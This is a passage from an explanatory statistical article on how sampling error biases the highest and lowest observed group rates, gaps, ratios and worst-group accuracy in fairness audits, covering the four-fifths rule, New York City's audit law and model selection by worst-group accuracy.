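For a given sample size, the distribution of the highest observed rate changes continuously with the gap between the true rates, but the limiting distribution jumps when the gap reaches zero. Fang and Santos, following earlier work by Andrews and Soares, take this jump as a sign that the limit describes finite samples poorly. If the true rates are 10% and 9.9%, for example, each group needs about 810,000 people before the gap equals three standard errors of a single group's observed rate. In an audit of ordinary size, the highest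 observed rate therefore behaves almost as if the true rates were equal, even though the limit for a fixed gap is a normal distribution with no bias.

A better approximation lets the gap shrink as the sample grows. Take two equally large groups of $n$ people with true rates $s$ and $s - h/\sqrt{n}$, for some fixed $h \ge 0$. Nobody believes that true rates move when an analyst collects more data. The device keeps the gap at a constant number of standard errors,

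$$c = \frac{h}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},$$

so that the limit preserves the difficulty of telling the groups apart. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent normal errors with variance $s(1-s)$. The result of Fang and Santos then gives

$$\sqrt{n}\left(\max_g \hat p_g - s\right) \to \max(Z_1,\; Z_2 - h).$$

The second group starts $h$ behind, so it raises the maximum only if its sampling error exceeds the first group's by more than $h$. Measured in standard errors, the maximum has distribution function $\Phi(z)\,\Phi(z + c)$, where $c$ is the gap $h$ in the same units. When $c = 0$, this is $\Phi(z)^2$, the distribution for a tie. As $c$ grows, the second factor approaches 1, and the distribution continuously approaches the standard normal.

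The mean of this limit has a closed form known as Clark's identity, which *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) uses for errors in terrain maps. For two groups of equal size, the bias in standard errors is

$$\sqrt{2}\left[\varphi\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt 2}\right) - \frac{c}{\sqrt 2}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{c}{\sqrt 2}\right)\right].$$

The table gives its value, the standard deviation, and the chance that the sample maximum falls below the highest true rate. The last row gives the prediction from the fixed-gap limit, which is the same for every gap above zero.

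| Gap between the true rates, in standard errors | Bias | Standard deviation | Chance of falling below the highest true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564 | 0.826 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.872 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.947 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.987 | 50% |
| Fixed-gap limit | 0 | 1 | 50% |

A gap of one standard error removes about two-thirds of the bias, and a gap of three removes almost all of it, so "a few standard errors" is a reasonable boundary for a near tie. This boundary shrinks as the groups get larger. When the true rate is near 10%, three standard errors are 4 percentage points for groups of 500 and 0.4 points for groups of 50,000.

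With enough data, any particular pair of unequal groups will eventually stop behaving like a tie. But no sample size is large enough for every pair, because two true rates can always be close enough to behave like one. Cárcamo and colleagues note the mathematical counterpart, which is that a delta method needs more than directional differentiability to keep the same limit when the true values shift with the sample size.

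An analyst also has to estimate the gap between the true rates from the same data. For the top two groups in PwC's audit, an ordinary 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −1.1 to 1.2 percentage points. That range includes both an exact tie and gaps wide enough for the highest pass rate to be distributed almost like an ordinary pass rate.

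## How do group size and the number of groups change the bias?

For $G$ equally large groups with the same true rate, the bias in standard errors is the average of the largest of $G$ independent standard normal variables. This average depends only on the number of groups. If we call it $c(G)$, then

$$\text{bias} \approx c(G)\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}, \qquad c(G) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,G\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{G-1}\,dz.$$

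The constant is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.564, for two groups and $1.5/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.846, for three. Michelen (2019) used the same constants in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* to find the average number of balls in the fullest bin when balls land at random in several bins. The exact values for four and five groups involve inverse cosines, and no general closed form is known.

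*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's values of $c(G)$ for up to ten options, which rise from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) goes up to 100, but lists the average distance between the largest and smallest of $G$ normal variables. Because the normal curve is symmetric, $c(G)$ is half that distance.

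### More groups, or the same people in smaller groups

An audit can add groups by including new people, so that every group keeps its size, or by dividing the same people more finely. The next table compares the bias in the two cases, in percentage points, when the true rate is 80% in every group.

| Groups | $c(G)$ | Bias with 500 people in each group | Group size if 5,000 people are split equally | Bias with 5,000 people in total |
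|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.0 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.8 | 500 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 3.3 | 250 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 4.0 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 4.5 | 50 | 14.2 |

With a fixed group size, the bias grows slowly. Going from 10 groups to 100 raises it by less than two-thirds. With a fixed total it grows fivefold over the same range, because each group is also a tenth as large. If $N$ people are split equally, $n = N/G$ and the formula becomes

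$$\text{bias} \approx c(G)\sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}.$$

When there are many groups, $c(G)$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln G}$, so the bias grows roughly as $\sqrt{G \ln G}$. Most of that growth comes from the groups getting smaller. Going from 2 groups to 100 multiplies $c(G)$ by 4.4 and $\sqrt{G}$ by 7.1, so the bias grows by a factor of 31.

Group size and the number of groups matter in audits that combine characteristics. NIST's face recognition tables, for example, divide people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. An auditor who splits 5,000 people that way should expect the highest observed success rate to be nine percentage points above that group's true rate, even if the system treats everyone alike.

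Van Hasselt simulated such a case by dividing 100,000 website visitors equally among 10, 100 or 1,000 advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50%. With 1,000 advertisements and 100 visitors for each, the highest observed click rate was on average more than 15 percentage points too high. The formula gives a bias of 16.2 points for 1,000 advertisements, 4.0 for 100 and 0.8 for 10.

Adding groups also makes more of the error systematic. When the groups are tied, squared bias accounts for about a third of the mean squared error with two groups, 87% with ten, and 97% with 100. As groups are added, the sample maximum varies less from sample to sample, while its average moves further from the true rate. Repeating a 100-group audit would therefore produce a similar error each time.

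### How much data a small bias needs

Halving the bias, like halving the standard error, takes four times as many people in every group. To keep the bias at a chosen level $b$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{c(G)^2\, s(1-s)}{b^2}$$

people. For a true rate of 80% and a bias of one percentage point, that is about 510 people per group when there are two groups, 3,800 when there are ten and 10,000 when there are 100. The totals are roughly 1,000, 38,000 and one million.

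The bias also depends on the true rate $s$. At a given group size, the bias in percentage points is largest when $s$ is 50% and three-fifths as large when $s$ is 10%. Relative to the true rate, however, the bias is largest for rare outcomes. If the true rate of false alarms is 1% in each of ten groups of 500 people, the highest observed rate averages about 1.7%.

### Approximations and guarantees for many groups

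Textbooks often replace $c(G)$ with $\sqrt{2 \ln G}$. This is an upper limit as well as an approximation, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_G$ be the groups' errors in standard errors, and pick any $\delta > 0$. Then

$$e^{\delta E[\max_g Z_g]} \le E\left[e^{\delta \max_g Z_g}\right] \le \sum_{g=1}^{G} E\left[e^{\delta Z_g}\right] = G e^{\delta^2/2}.$$

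The first step is Jensen's inequality, since the exponential function is convex. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. The last uses a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\delta$ gives

$$E\left[\max_g Z_g\right] \le \frac{\ln G}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2},$$

and the right side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2 \ln G}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln G}$. The proof never uses independence, so the limit also holds for groups whose errors are correlated.

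As an estimate of the bias, though, this limit is poor at the sizes that audits use. It is more than twice the correct value for two groups, 39% too high for ten and still 21% too high for 100. A formula in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, explains the slow improvement. The average of the largest of $G$ normal variables is

$$\sqrt{2\ln G} - \frac{\ln\ln G + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln G}}$$

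plus a smaller remainder, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The correction shrinks only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{\ln G}$. Including it brings the figure for 100 groups down from 3.03 to 2.56, close to the correct 2.51.

Cook gives a more convenient approximation, which any spreadsheet can calculate:

$$c(G) \approx \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{G - 0.375}{G + 0.25}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The next table compares this approximation with the two upper limits, all in standard errors.

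| Groups | $c(G)$ | Cook's approximation | $\sqrt{2\ln G}$ | $\sqrt{G-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.589 | 1.177 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.180 | 1.794 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 1.547 | 2.146 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 1.868 | 2.448 | 4.36 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 2.243 | 2.797 | 7 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 2.499 | 3.035 | 9.95 |

The last column needs no normal curve at all. Van Hasselt quotes a bound that Aven published in 1985, which covers unbiased estimates with any distributions and any true values:

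$$\text{bias} \le \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_g)}.$$

If all the variances are equal, the bound is $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard errors. For ten groups, the bias can be at most 3 standard errors, compared with 1.54 when the errors are independent and normal.

The bound is loose because it also allows for extreme dependence between the estimates. Suppose two estimates are each one standard error too high or too low, with equal probability. If they are independent, at least one is too high in 75% of samples, and the maximum is too high by half a standard error on average. If one is always high when the other is low, the maximum is always a full standard error too high, which is the bound for $G = 2$. If both are always high or low together, there is no bias. This example comes from Smith and Winkler's original paper, as reproduced by Ben-Haim. Groups made up of different people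 usually have independent errors. Overlapping groups, such as "women" and "Asian women", share some people, so their errors are positively correlated, which lowers the bias.

For rates there is a tighter guarantee. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, bounds the bias of several measures of how badly a model serves a population, including the loss of the worst-off group. When the loss is an error rate and every group has $n$ people, the highest observed error rate is too high by at most

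$$\frac{\ln(eG)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(eG)}{n}}$$

on average, where $v$ is the largest value of $s_g(1-s_g)$ and $e \approx 2.718$. This holds at every sample size. For ten groups of 500 with an error rate of 20%, it allows 4.8 points, compared with 5.4 from Aven's bound and 2.8 from the normal formula. For 100 groups of 50, it allows 23 points and Aven's bound 56.

Let $d_G$ be a centring value close to $\sqrt{2\ln G}$. As the number of groups $G$ grows, the distribution of $d_G(\max_g Z_g - d_G)$ approaches a Gumbel distribution, whose distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks* (2019) extends this result from normal variables to sums of many independent terms, provided the normal curve describes the sums accurately far enough into the tail. Observed rates are such sums, divided by $n$. But an audit with a handful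 of groups is far from this limit. The maximum of five tied groups has a skewness of only 0.30, compared with 1.14 for the Gumbel distribution. For such an audit, $\Phi(z)^G$ is more accurate and just as easy to compute.

### Where the normal curve fails

With more groups, the maximum lies further into the tail, where a normal curve fits a binomial distribution worst. If the number of groups grows while each keeps the same $n$, some group eventually has a perfect score and the maximum can't rise any further. As *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) explains, the maximum of binomial counts then has no useful limiting distribution. It has a Gumbel limit only if the size of the groups grows along with the number of groups.

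Chang (2026), in *Notes on constants for maxima of Rademacher averages*, works out the effect of this ceiling when the true rate is 50%. Until the ceiling matters, the largest deviation from 50% in either direction averages between $0.42\sqrt{\ln(2G)/n}$ and $0.71\sqrt{\ln(2G)/n}$, for any number of groups $G$ and any group size $n$. With eight groups of two people each, however, at least one group has an observed rate of 0% or 100% with probability 255/256.

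When the true rate is close to 100%, the highest observed rate has little room to exceed it. For example, if a model has a true accuracy of 99% in each of ten groups of 50 people, the normal formula predicts that the highest observed accuracy will be 2.2 points too high on average, or 101.2%. The actual bias is 1.0 point, because at least one group almost always has no errors. The lowest observed accuracy is 2.5 points too low on average, more than the 2.2 points the formula predicts.

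An exact calculation avoids the problem. Let $F(k)$ be the binomial probability that a group of $n$ people has at most $k$ successes. The highest count among $G$ groups exceeds $k$ with probability $1 - F(k)^G$. The average of a count is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, so

$$E[\text{highest count}] = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[1 - F(k)^G\right].$$

Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average of the sample maximum. For two groups of two people with a true rate of 1/2, $F(0) = 1/4$ and $F(1) = 3/4$. The sum is $15/16 + 7/16 = 1.375$, and dividing by $n = 2$ gives 0.6875, the same value found earlier by listing all 16 cases. The normal formula gives 0.699.

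The last row of the fixed-total table is the least reliable. For 100 groups of 50 people and a true rate of 80%, the exact average of the highest observed rate is 92.8%, so the bias is 12.8 percentage points rather than the 14.2 given by the normal formula. The lowest observed rate averages 64.9%, which is 15.1 points too low. The normal formula gives the same bias in both directions because the normal curve is symmetric, but a rate of 80% has more room to fall than to rise. With ten groups of 500, the normal formula is off by only about 0.03 points.

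### Groups of different sizes

Real groups are rarely equal. For two groups with the same true rate, let $t$ be the standard error of the difference between their observed rates. If their errors are independent,

$$t = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2},$$

and the bias is $t/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4t$. The larger standard error dominates $t$, so the smaller group largely determines the bias. Suppose again that 5,000 people have a true rate of 80%. Two groups of 2,500 give a bias of 0.45 percentage points. If the groups have 4,500 and 500 people, the bias is 0.75 points, and if they have 4,900 and 100, it is 1.6.

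Adding data on the larger groups hardly reduces the bias if one group stays very small. One of the groups in New York City's example audit had only four members. If the true success rate were 80% for every group, all four would succeed in 41% of samples. The highest observed rate would then be at least eight percentage points too high on average, no matter how many people were in the other groups.

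With only two tied groups, each has the higher observed rate about half the time, whatever their sizes. With more groups, the small ones usually have the highest and lowest observed rates. For example, if ten groups are tied, five with 100 people each and five with 900, then by the normal approximation one of the small groups has the highest observed rate in about 87% of samples, and by symmetry one of them has the lowest just as often. The bias is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if the same 5,000 people formed ten equal groups. Almost all of the 4.8 points comes from the five small groups, which would produce a bias of 4.7 points on their own.

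This particularly affects minorities because, as Cousins points out, marginalised groups often have the least data. In an audit with no real differences between groups, they will regularly appear at both ends of the ranking, as the best served in one year and the worst served in the next. Rajkumar also identifies very small groups as a problem for the min-max ratio, because their rates are so imprecise.

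For exact calculations with unequal groups, a product replaces the power. If $F_g(x)$ is the probability that group $g$'s observed rate is at most $x$, the average of the sample maximum is

$$\int_0^1 \left[1 - \prod_{g=1}^{G} F_g(x)\right] dx.$$

An auditor who can choose whom to sample next should focus on the groups that could have the most extreme average, rather than sample groups equally or in proportion to the population. Cousins gives an example in which two groups' true average benefits from a system are 1 and 10, and the auditor wants to estimate the lower one. Once the auditor knows the second group's average to within 9, more data on that group doesn't help, and all further samples should come from the first. When the groups are nearly tied, the auditor needs precise estimates for every group that could be the extreme one.

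### When the true rates differ

A tie is the worst case for groups of a given precision. Suppose instead that the first of two groups has the higher true rate, by an amount $D$. The bias is then the average amount by which the second group's observed rate exceeds the first's, counting zero when it does not. The difference $\hat p_2 - \hat p_1$ is approximately normal with mean $-D$ and standard deviation $t$. Averaging its positive part gives

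$$\text{bias} \approx t\,\varphi\left(\frac{D}{t}\right) - D\,\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{t}\right).$$

This generalises the earlier near-tie formula to groups of any size. It also works for overlapping groups, if $t$ accounts for the correlation between their errors.

The selective error is the bias plus the average regret, which is $D\,\Phi(-D/t)$ for two groups. The $D\,\Phi(-D/t)$ terms cancel, leaving $t\,\varphi(D/t)$. The table shows how quickly each quantity falls as the gap widens.

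| True gap $D$ | Bias, as a share of its value at a tie | Selective error, as a share of its value at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| $0.5t$ | 50% | 88% |
| $t$ | 21% | 61% |
| $1.5t$ | 7% | 32% |
| $2t$ | 2% | 14% |
| $3t$ | 0.1% | 1% |

Once the gap exceeds $2t$, the bias is nearly gone. For two groups of 500 with true rates of 80% and 75%, $t$ is 2.6 points and the bias is 0.03 points, compared with 1.0 if both rates were 80%. The selective error falls more slowly as the gap grows. In Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation of three options with equally spaced true values, this error, the average disappointment, is 0.85 standard errors when the options are tied, 0.21 when they are two standard errors apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

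Three or more unequal groups have no formula this short, but the two-group formula still gives an upper limit on the bias. When other groups exceed the leader, the largest excess is at most the sum of all their excesses. The total bias is therefore at most the sum of the two-group biases between the leader and each other group. Groups far behind the leader add almost nothing to that sum.

PwC's audit shows that only a few groups may contribute much to the bias. If its observed pass rates were the true ones, the rate for Black applicants would be three percentage points below the highest rate, more than four times the standard error of that difference, and the rates for the two remaining groups would be even lower. Almost all of the bias in the highest observed rate would therefore come from the near tie between White applicants and applicants of two or more races. The bias would be 0.21 percentage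 points, slightly below the 0.24 for an exact tie.

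## What does this do to worst-group accuracy, gaps and ratios?

If every group has the same true rate, the true max-min gap is 0 and the true min-max ratio is 1. The observed gap can't be below 0 and the observed ratio can't be above 1, so chance can only make equal groups look unequal. An excess in the highest observed rate and a shortfall in the lowest both widen the gap and lower the ratio, so the two errors add up.

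For equally large groups with the same true rate, the average observed gap is $2c(G)$ standard errors, where $c(G)$ is the constant from the previous section. With 500 people per group and a true rate of 10%, the average gap is 1.5 percentage points for two groups, 3.1 for five and 4.1 for ten. With two groups, the gap is $|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2|$, which in large samples follows a half-normal distribution, the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero.

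### The ratio when two groups are equal

The ratio falls short of 1 by the gap divided by the highest rate:

$$1 - \frac{\min_g \hat p_g}{\max_g \hat p_g} = \frac{\max_g \hat p_g - \min_g \hat p_g}{\max_g \hat p_g}.$$

Rajkumar's Proposition 2 gives the large-sample distribution of this shortfall for two groups of $N/2$ people with the same true rate $s$. Write $\sigma = \sqrt{s(1-s)}$. By the central limit theorem, each observed rate is approximately $s + \sqrt{2}\,\sigma Z_g/\sqrt{N}$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The gap is then $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma|Z_1 - Z_2|/\sqrt{N}$. The highest observed rate in the denominator converges to $s$, so

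$$\sqrt{N}\left(\frac{\min_g \hat p_g}{\max_g \hat p_g} - 1\right) \to -\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{s}\,|Z_1 - Z_2|.$$

The difference $Z_1 - Z_2$ is normal with variance 2, so the limit has the same distribution as

$$-2\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}\;|Z|$$

for a single standard normal variable $Z$. This is a half-normal distribution on the negative side of zero. For a true rate of 10%, it is $-6|Z|$.

The next table gives the values that the limiting distributions predict for the two cases in Rajkumar's simulation, each with a million applications.

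| | True rates of 10% and 5% | Both true rates 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average observed ratio | 0.5000 | 0.9952 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0037 | 0.0036 |
| Skewness | 0 | −1.0 |
| Samples below the true ratio | 50% | 99.9% |

The standard deviation is almost the same in both cases. But when the groups' true success rates are equal, the average error is larger than the standard deviation, and the observed ratio reaches 1 only if both groups have the same number of successes. In the simulation, the smoothed ratio stayed close to normally distributed even when the true rates were equal, provided the smoothing was strong enough.

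An average error of 0.005 hardly matters with a million applications, but with 500 people per group, the observed ratio averages only about 0.86 for two equal groups and 0.73 for five.

### How often equal groups fall below 0.8

Auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, a threshold from US employment guidelines. Suppose two groups each have 500 people and a true rate of 10%, so the standard error of each observed rate is 0.01342. The ratio is below 0.8 if either group's observed rate is less than 0.8 times the other's.

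To find the chance that the first group's rate is that low, consider $\hat p_1 - 0.8\,\hat p_2$. Its average is $0.10 - 0.08 = 0.02$, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.8^2} \times 0.01342 = 0.01718.$$

The difference is negative only if it falls more than 1.164 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of 12.2%. The second group is equally likely to be the low one, and the two events cannot happen together, so the total probability is about 24%. Proposition 2 alone would give 29%, because it uses 10% for the highest observed rate, which actually averages 10.8%.

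With five groups, start from the one with the highest observed rate and suppose that it is $z$ standard errors above 10%. The ratio stays at or above 0.8 only if the other four rates all lie between 0.8 times that rate and the rate itself. Therefore

$$P(\text{ratio} \ge 0.8) \approx 5\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\left[\Phi(z) - \Phi(0.8z - 1.49)\right]^4 dz \approx 0.23,$$

where 1.49 is 0.02 divided by the standard error. Allowing for the fact that counts are whole numbers raises this to 24%, so the ratio is below 0.8 in about 76% of samples. A tool that treats five groups identically would fail this check three times out of four.

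The risk depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The ratio depends on the size of errors relative to the true rate, and these relative errors are larger for rare outcomes. The table gives the chance that two equal groups produce a ratio below 0.8, using the normal approximation.

| True rate in both groups | 200 people per group | 500 per group | 2,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 42% | 11% |
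| 10% | 46% | 24% | 2% |
| 20% | 27% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.05% | almost 0 |

At a true rate of 10%, two groups need about 1,400 people each to bring the chance below 5%. For five groups, about 2,900 each is enough, based on adding up the chances for all ten pairs.

Counting failures instead of successes also changes the ratio between groups, though not the max-min gap. If two groups of 500 both have a true pass rate of 90%, the ratio of their observed pass rates will practically never fall below 0.8, but the ratio of their observed rejection rates will fall below it in 24% of samples.

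Rajkumar proposes a significance test instead of simply comparing the observed ratio with 0.8. The analyst subtracts 0.8 from the ratio, divides by its estimated standard error, and concludes that the true ratio is below 0.8 only if the result is below −1.645. This should give a false alarm at most 5% of the time. With two groups of 500 and a true rate of 10% in both, the test on the plain ratio gives a false alarm in about 1% of samples. With five such groups, it does so in about 8%, even though the true ratio is 1, well above the threshold. The test accounts for error in the two rates it compares, but not for their selection as the highest and lowest of five. Rajkumar acknowledges this second source of error.

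### The four-fifths rule and New York's audits

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies issued in 1978. Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer is then expected to show that its procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to an article in the National Law Review.

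The Guidelines allow for chance. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and agencies may look at results from a longer period. Employers need to check for adverse impact each year only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the employer's relevant workforce.

In 1979 the agencies published an example in which an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.75. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agencies said they would not infer adverse impact from such numbers alone. If both groups had a true rate of 19%, samples of this size would give a ratio below 0.8 about 64% of the time.

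On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on legal questions, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, an objection unrelated to sampling error.

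Several agencies have since acted on that view. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department rescinded its only regulations that included them, effective 26 October. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its version in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the proposal to the White House for review.

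Rescission would not end lawsuits over unequal selection rates. Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII itself in 1991, and the EEOC (2026) notes that its power to make binding rules under that law covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) advises employers that they can still face such claims, because the June opinion lacks the force of law.

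New York City's Local Law 144 is separate from this dispute. Its audit rule uses the same ratio but sets no pass mark, and the employer only has to publish the results. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the category's size and selection rate.

A percentage cutoff does little to control sampling error, which depends on the number of people in the group. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, a group of 20 is large enough to include. In an audit the size of PwC's (83,358 applications), the auditor could leave out a group of 1,600. At a true rate of 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points for the group of 20 and 1 point for the group of 1,600.

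### Worst-group accuracy with many groups

Worst-group accuracy has the same bias as the other two metrics, but an individual estimate can be too high or too low. If all groups have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest observed accuracy can still exceed 80%, though this is very unlikely with many groups.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, studied the metric with unusually many groups. They used software to redraw photographs of subjects such as birds, plants and aircraft, each in 20 styles, including "cloud" and "fauvism painting". A group is one class of subject in one style, so an experiment with $K$ classes and $K$ styles has $K^2$ groups. Their experiments had 4, 16, 64 or 144. In the training data, each class appeared mostly in one style, which makes a model more likely to recognise the style instead of the subject.

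They argue that worst-group accuracy must fall as $K$ grows, even if no group is harder than another. In their model, the groups' accuracies are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Adding draws can only lower the minimum, so its average falls. This part of the argument is correct. They then give the average as exactly

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln K^2}.$$

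For normal variables, the square root is only an upper limit on the drop, and the correct multiplier is $c(K^2)$.

| $K$ | Groups | Multiplier in *Stylized Meta-Album* | Correct multiplier for normal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.35 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| 12 | 144 | 3.15 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 400 | 3.46 | 2.97 |

The formula overstates the drop by 62% for four groups and by 17% for 400. With 400 groups, an average accuracy of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points, it gives an impossible worst-group accuracy of about −15%.

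The independence assumption is also doubtful here. Each photograph appears in every style, and all its versions go into the same part of the data, so the groups for one class contain the same photographs. A photograph that is hard to recognise in one style is probably hard in others, which would make the groups' errors positively correlated and the bias smaller.

It matters more how much of $\sigma$ is sampling error. If the accuracies vary because some groups really are harder, a larger collection contains worse groups and the lower minimum is accurate. Only the part of the drop due to sampling error is bias. Suppose 64 groups have 50 test images each and an average accuracy of 80%, so the sampling error is about 5.7 points. If all the true accuracies are equal, the minimum is about 13 points too low on average. If they vary normally with a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed accuracies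 have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 5.7^2} = 11.5$ points, and the bias is only $2.34 \times (11.5 - 10)$, or about 3.5 points.

In the experiments, adding groups did not always lower the minimum. When Mussard and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy rose between $K=2$ and $K=4$ in four of six datasets, then fell in all six at $K=8$. Changing $K$ also changes the task and the training data, and the researchers suggest that training on more styles helps a model ignore them.

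### Choosing a model by its worst group

Noise in the minimum also makes it less reliable for choosing between models. One of the datasets, Texture-DTD, has 120 images per group, of which at most 24 are available for comparing models. If a model were right half the time in each of 64 groups of 24 images, and its errors were independent, its lowest observed accuracy would average about 27%. A developer who tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy may be choosing mostly by luck.

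Mussard and colleagues tested a steadier criterion, the average accuracy of the three worst groups. They used it only to choose settings, and judged the final models by ordinary worst-group accuracy on new images. Each result averages 50 runs of a training method that cuts every group to the same size. The table shows the final worst-group accuracy with 64 groups, in per cent, and its standard errors.

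| Dataset | Settings chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by the worst group | Chosen by the three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8 ± 2.1 | 21.5 ± 1.1 | 22.7 ± 2.3 |
| Birds | 85.3 ± 3.4 | 84.2 ± 3.2 | 94.2 ± 0.2 |
| Dogs | 31.2 ± 1.4 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 34.3 ± 1.4 |
| Plt-Net (plants) | 64.3 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 1.0 |
| Resisc (aerial images) | 56.9 ± 1.1 | 55.5 ± 1.6 | 59.1 ± 1.2 |
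| Texture-DTD | 5.4 ± 0.8 | 4.3 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.0 |

In five of the six datasets, averaging three groups gave a better result than using the single worst group. The improvement was more than three standard errors for Birds and Plt-Net, and less than two for the other three. With 16 groups, averaging three groups did better in three datasets and worse in three.

More surprisingly, in four of the six datasets, choosing settings by overall accuracy led to higher worst-group accuracy than choosing them by worst-group accuracy itself, though most of these differences are small. The researchers' explanation is that the worst group's score is often too noisy, or too close to zero, to be a good guide when searching for settings.

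### Comparisons that mislead

Because the bias depends on the number of groups, a tool that is equally fair for two attributes can look fair for one and unfair for the other. New York's audits must report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which can mean 2, 7 and 14 groups. Suppose 5,000 people apply, each has a 30% chance of passing, and the groups within each breakdown are the same size.

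| Division | People per group | Average gap (points) | Average ratio | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.97 | almost 0 |
| Race and ethnicity | 714 | 4.6 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Both combined | 357 | 8.3 | 0.76 | 80% |

The tool in this audit has no differences between groups, but a reader of the results might conclude that it treats men and women alike while harming particular combinations of sex and race. That pattern does occur in real systems, which is a good reason to examine combinations. Comparing two employers' ratios can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist if one employer has far fewer applicants.

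Observed worst-group accuracy can also rank two models wrongly when one is equally accurate across groups and the other is not, because the bias is largest when groups are tied. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten groups, while model B has 90% in nine groups and 76% in the tenth. Model A has the higher true worst-group accuracy. But with 100 test cases per group, its lowest observed accuracy averages about 74%, because any of its ten groups can have an unlucky sample. Model B's lowest observed accuracy almost always comes from the tenth group and averages about 76%. If the two models have separate test samples, model B has the higher observed worst-group accuracy nearly two-thirds of the time.

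For the same reason, progress over time can look smaller than it is. If one group's true rate is 80% and a developer raises the other's from 75% to 80%, the true gap falls from five points to zero. With 500 people in each group, the average observed gap falls only from 5.1 to 2.0 points. A regulator who sees the remaining two points may ask for further changes to the model even though the true rates are already equal.

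Fairness software does not correct for this automatically. By default, Fairlearn reports gaps and ratios as single numbers. It can also run a bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, and report how much each metric varies across the samples. For metrics based on the highest or lowest group rate, this can add the bias a second time, because the bootstrap treats the observed rates as the true ones even though they already differ by chance. For two groups of 500 with a true rate of 80%, the true gap is zero, the observed gap averages 2.0 points, and the gap in the bootstrap samples averages 2.9.

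### When a small group's low rate is real

Leaving out small groups may remove most of the bias, but a small group can have a low rate because the system really does serve it badly. An audit that leaves that group out will miss the problem.

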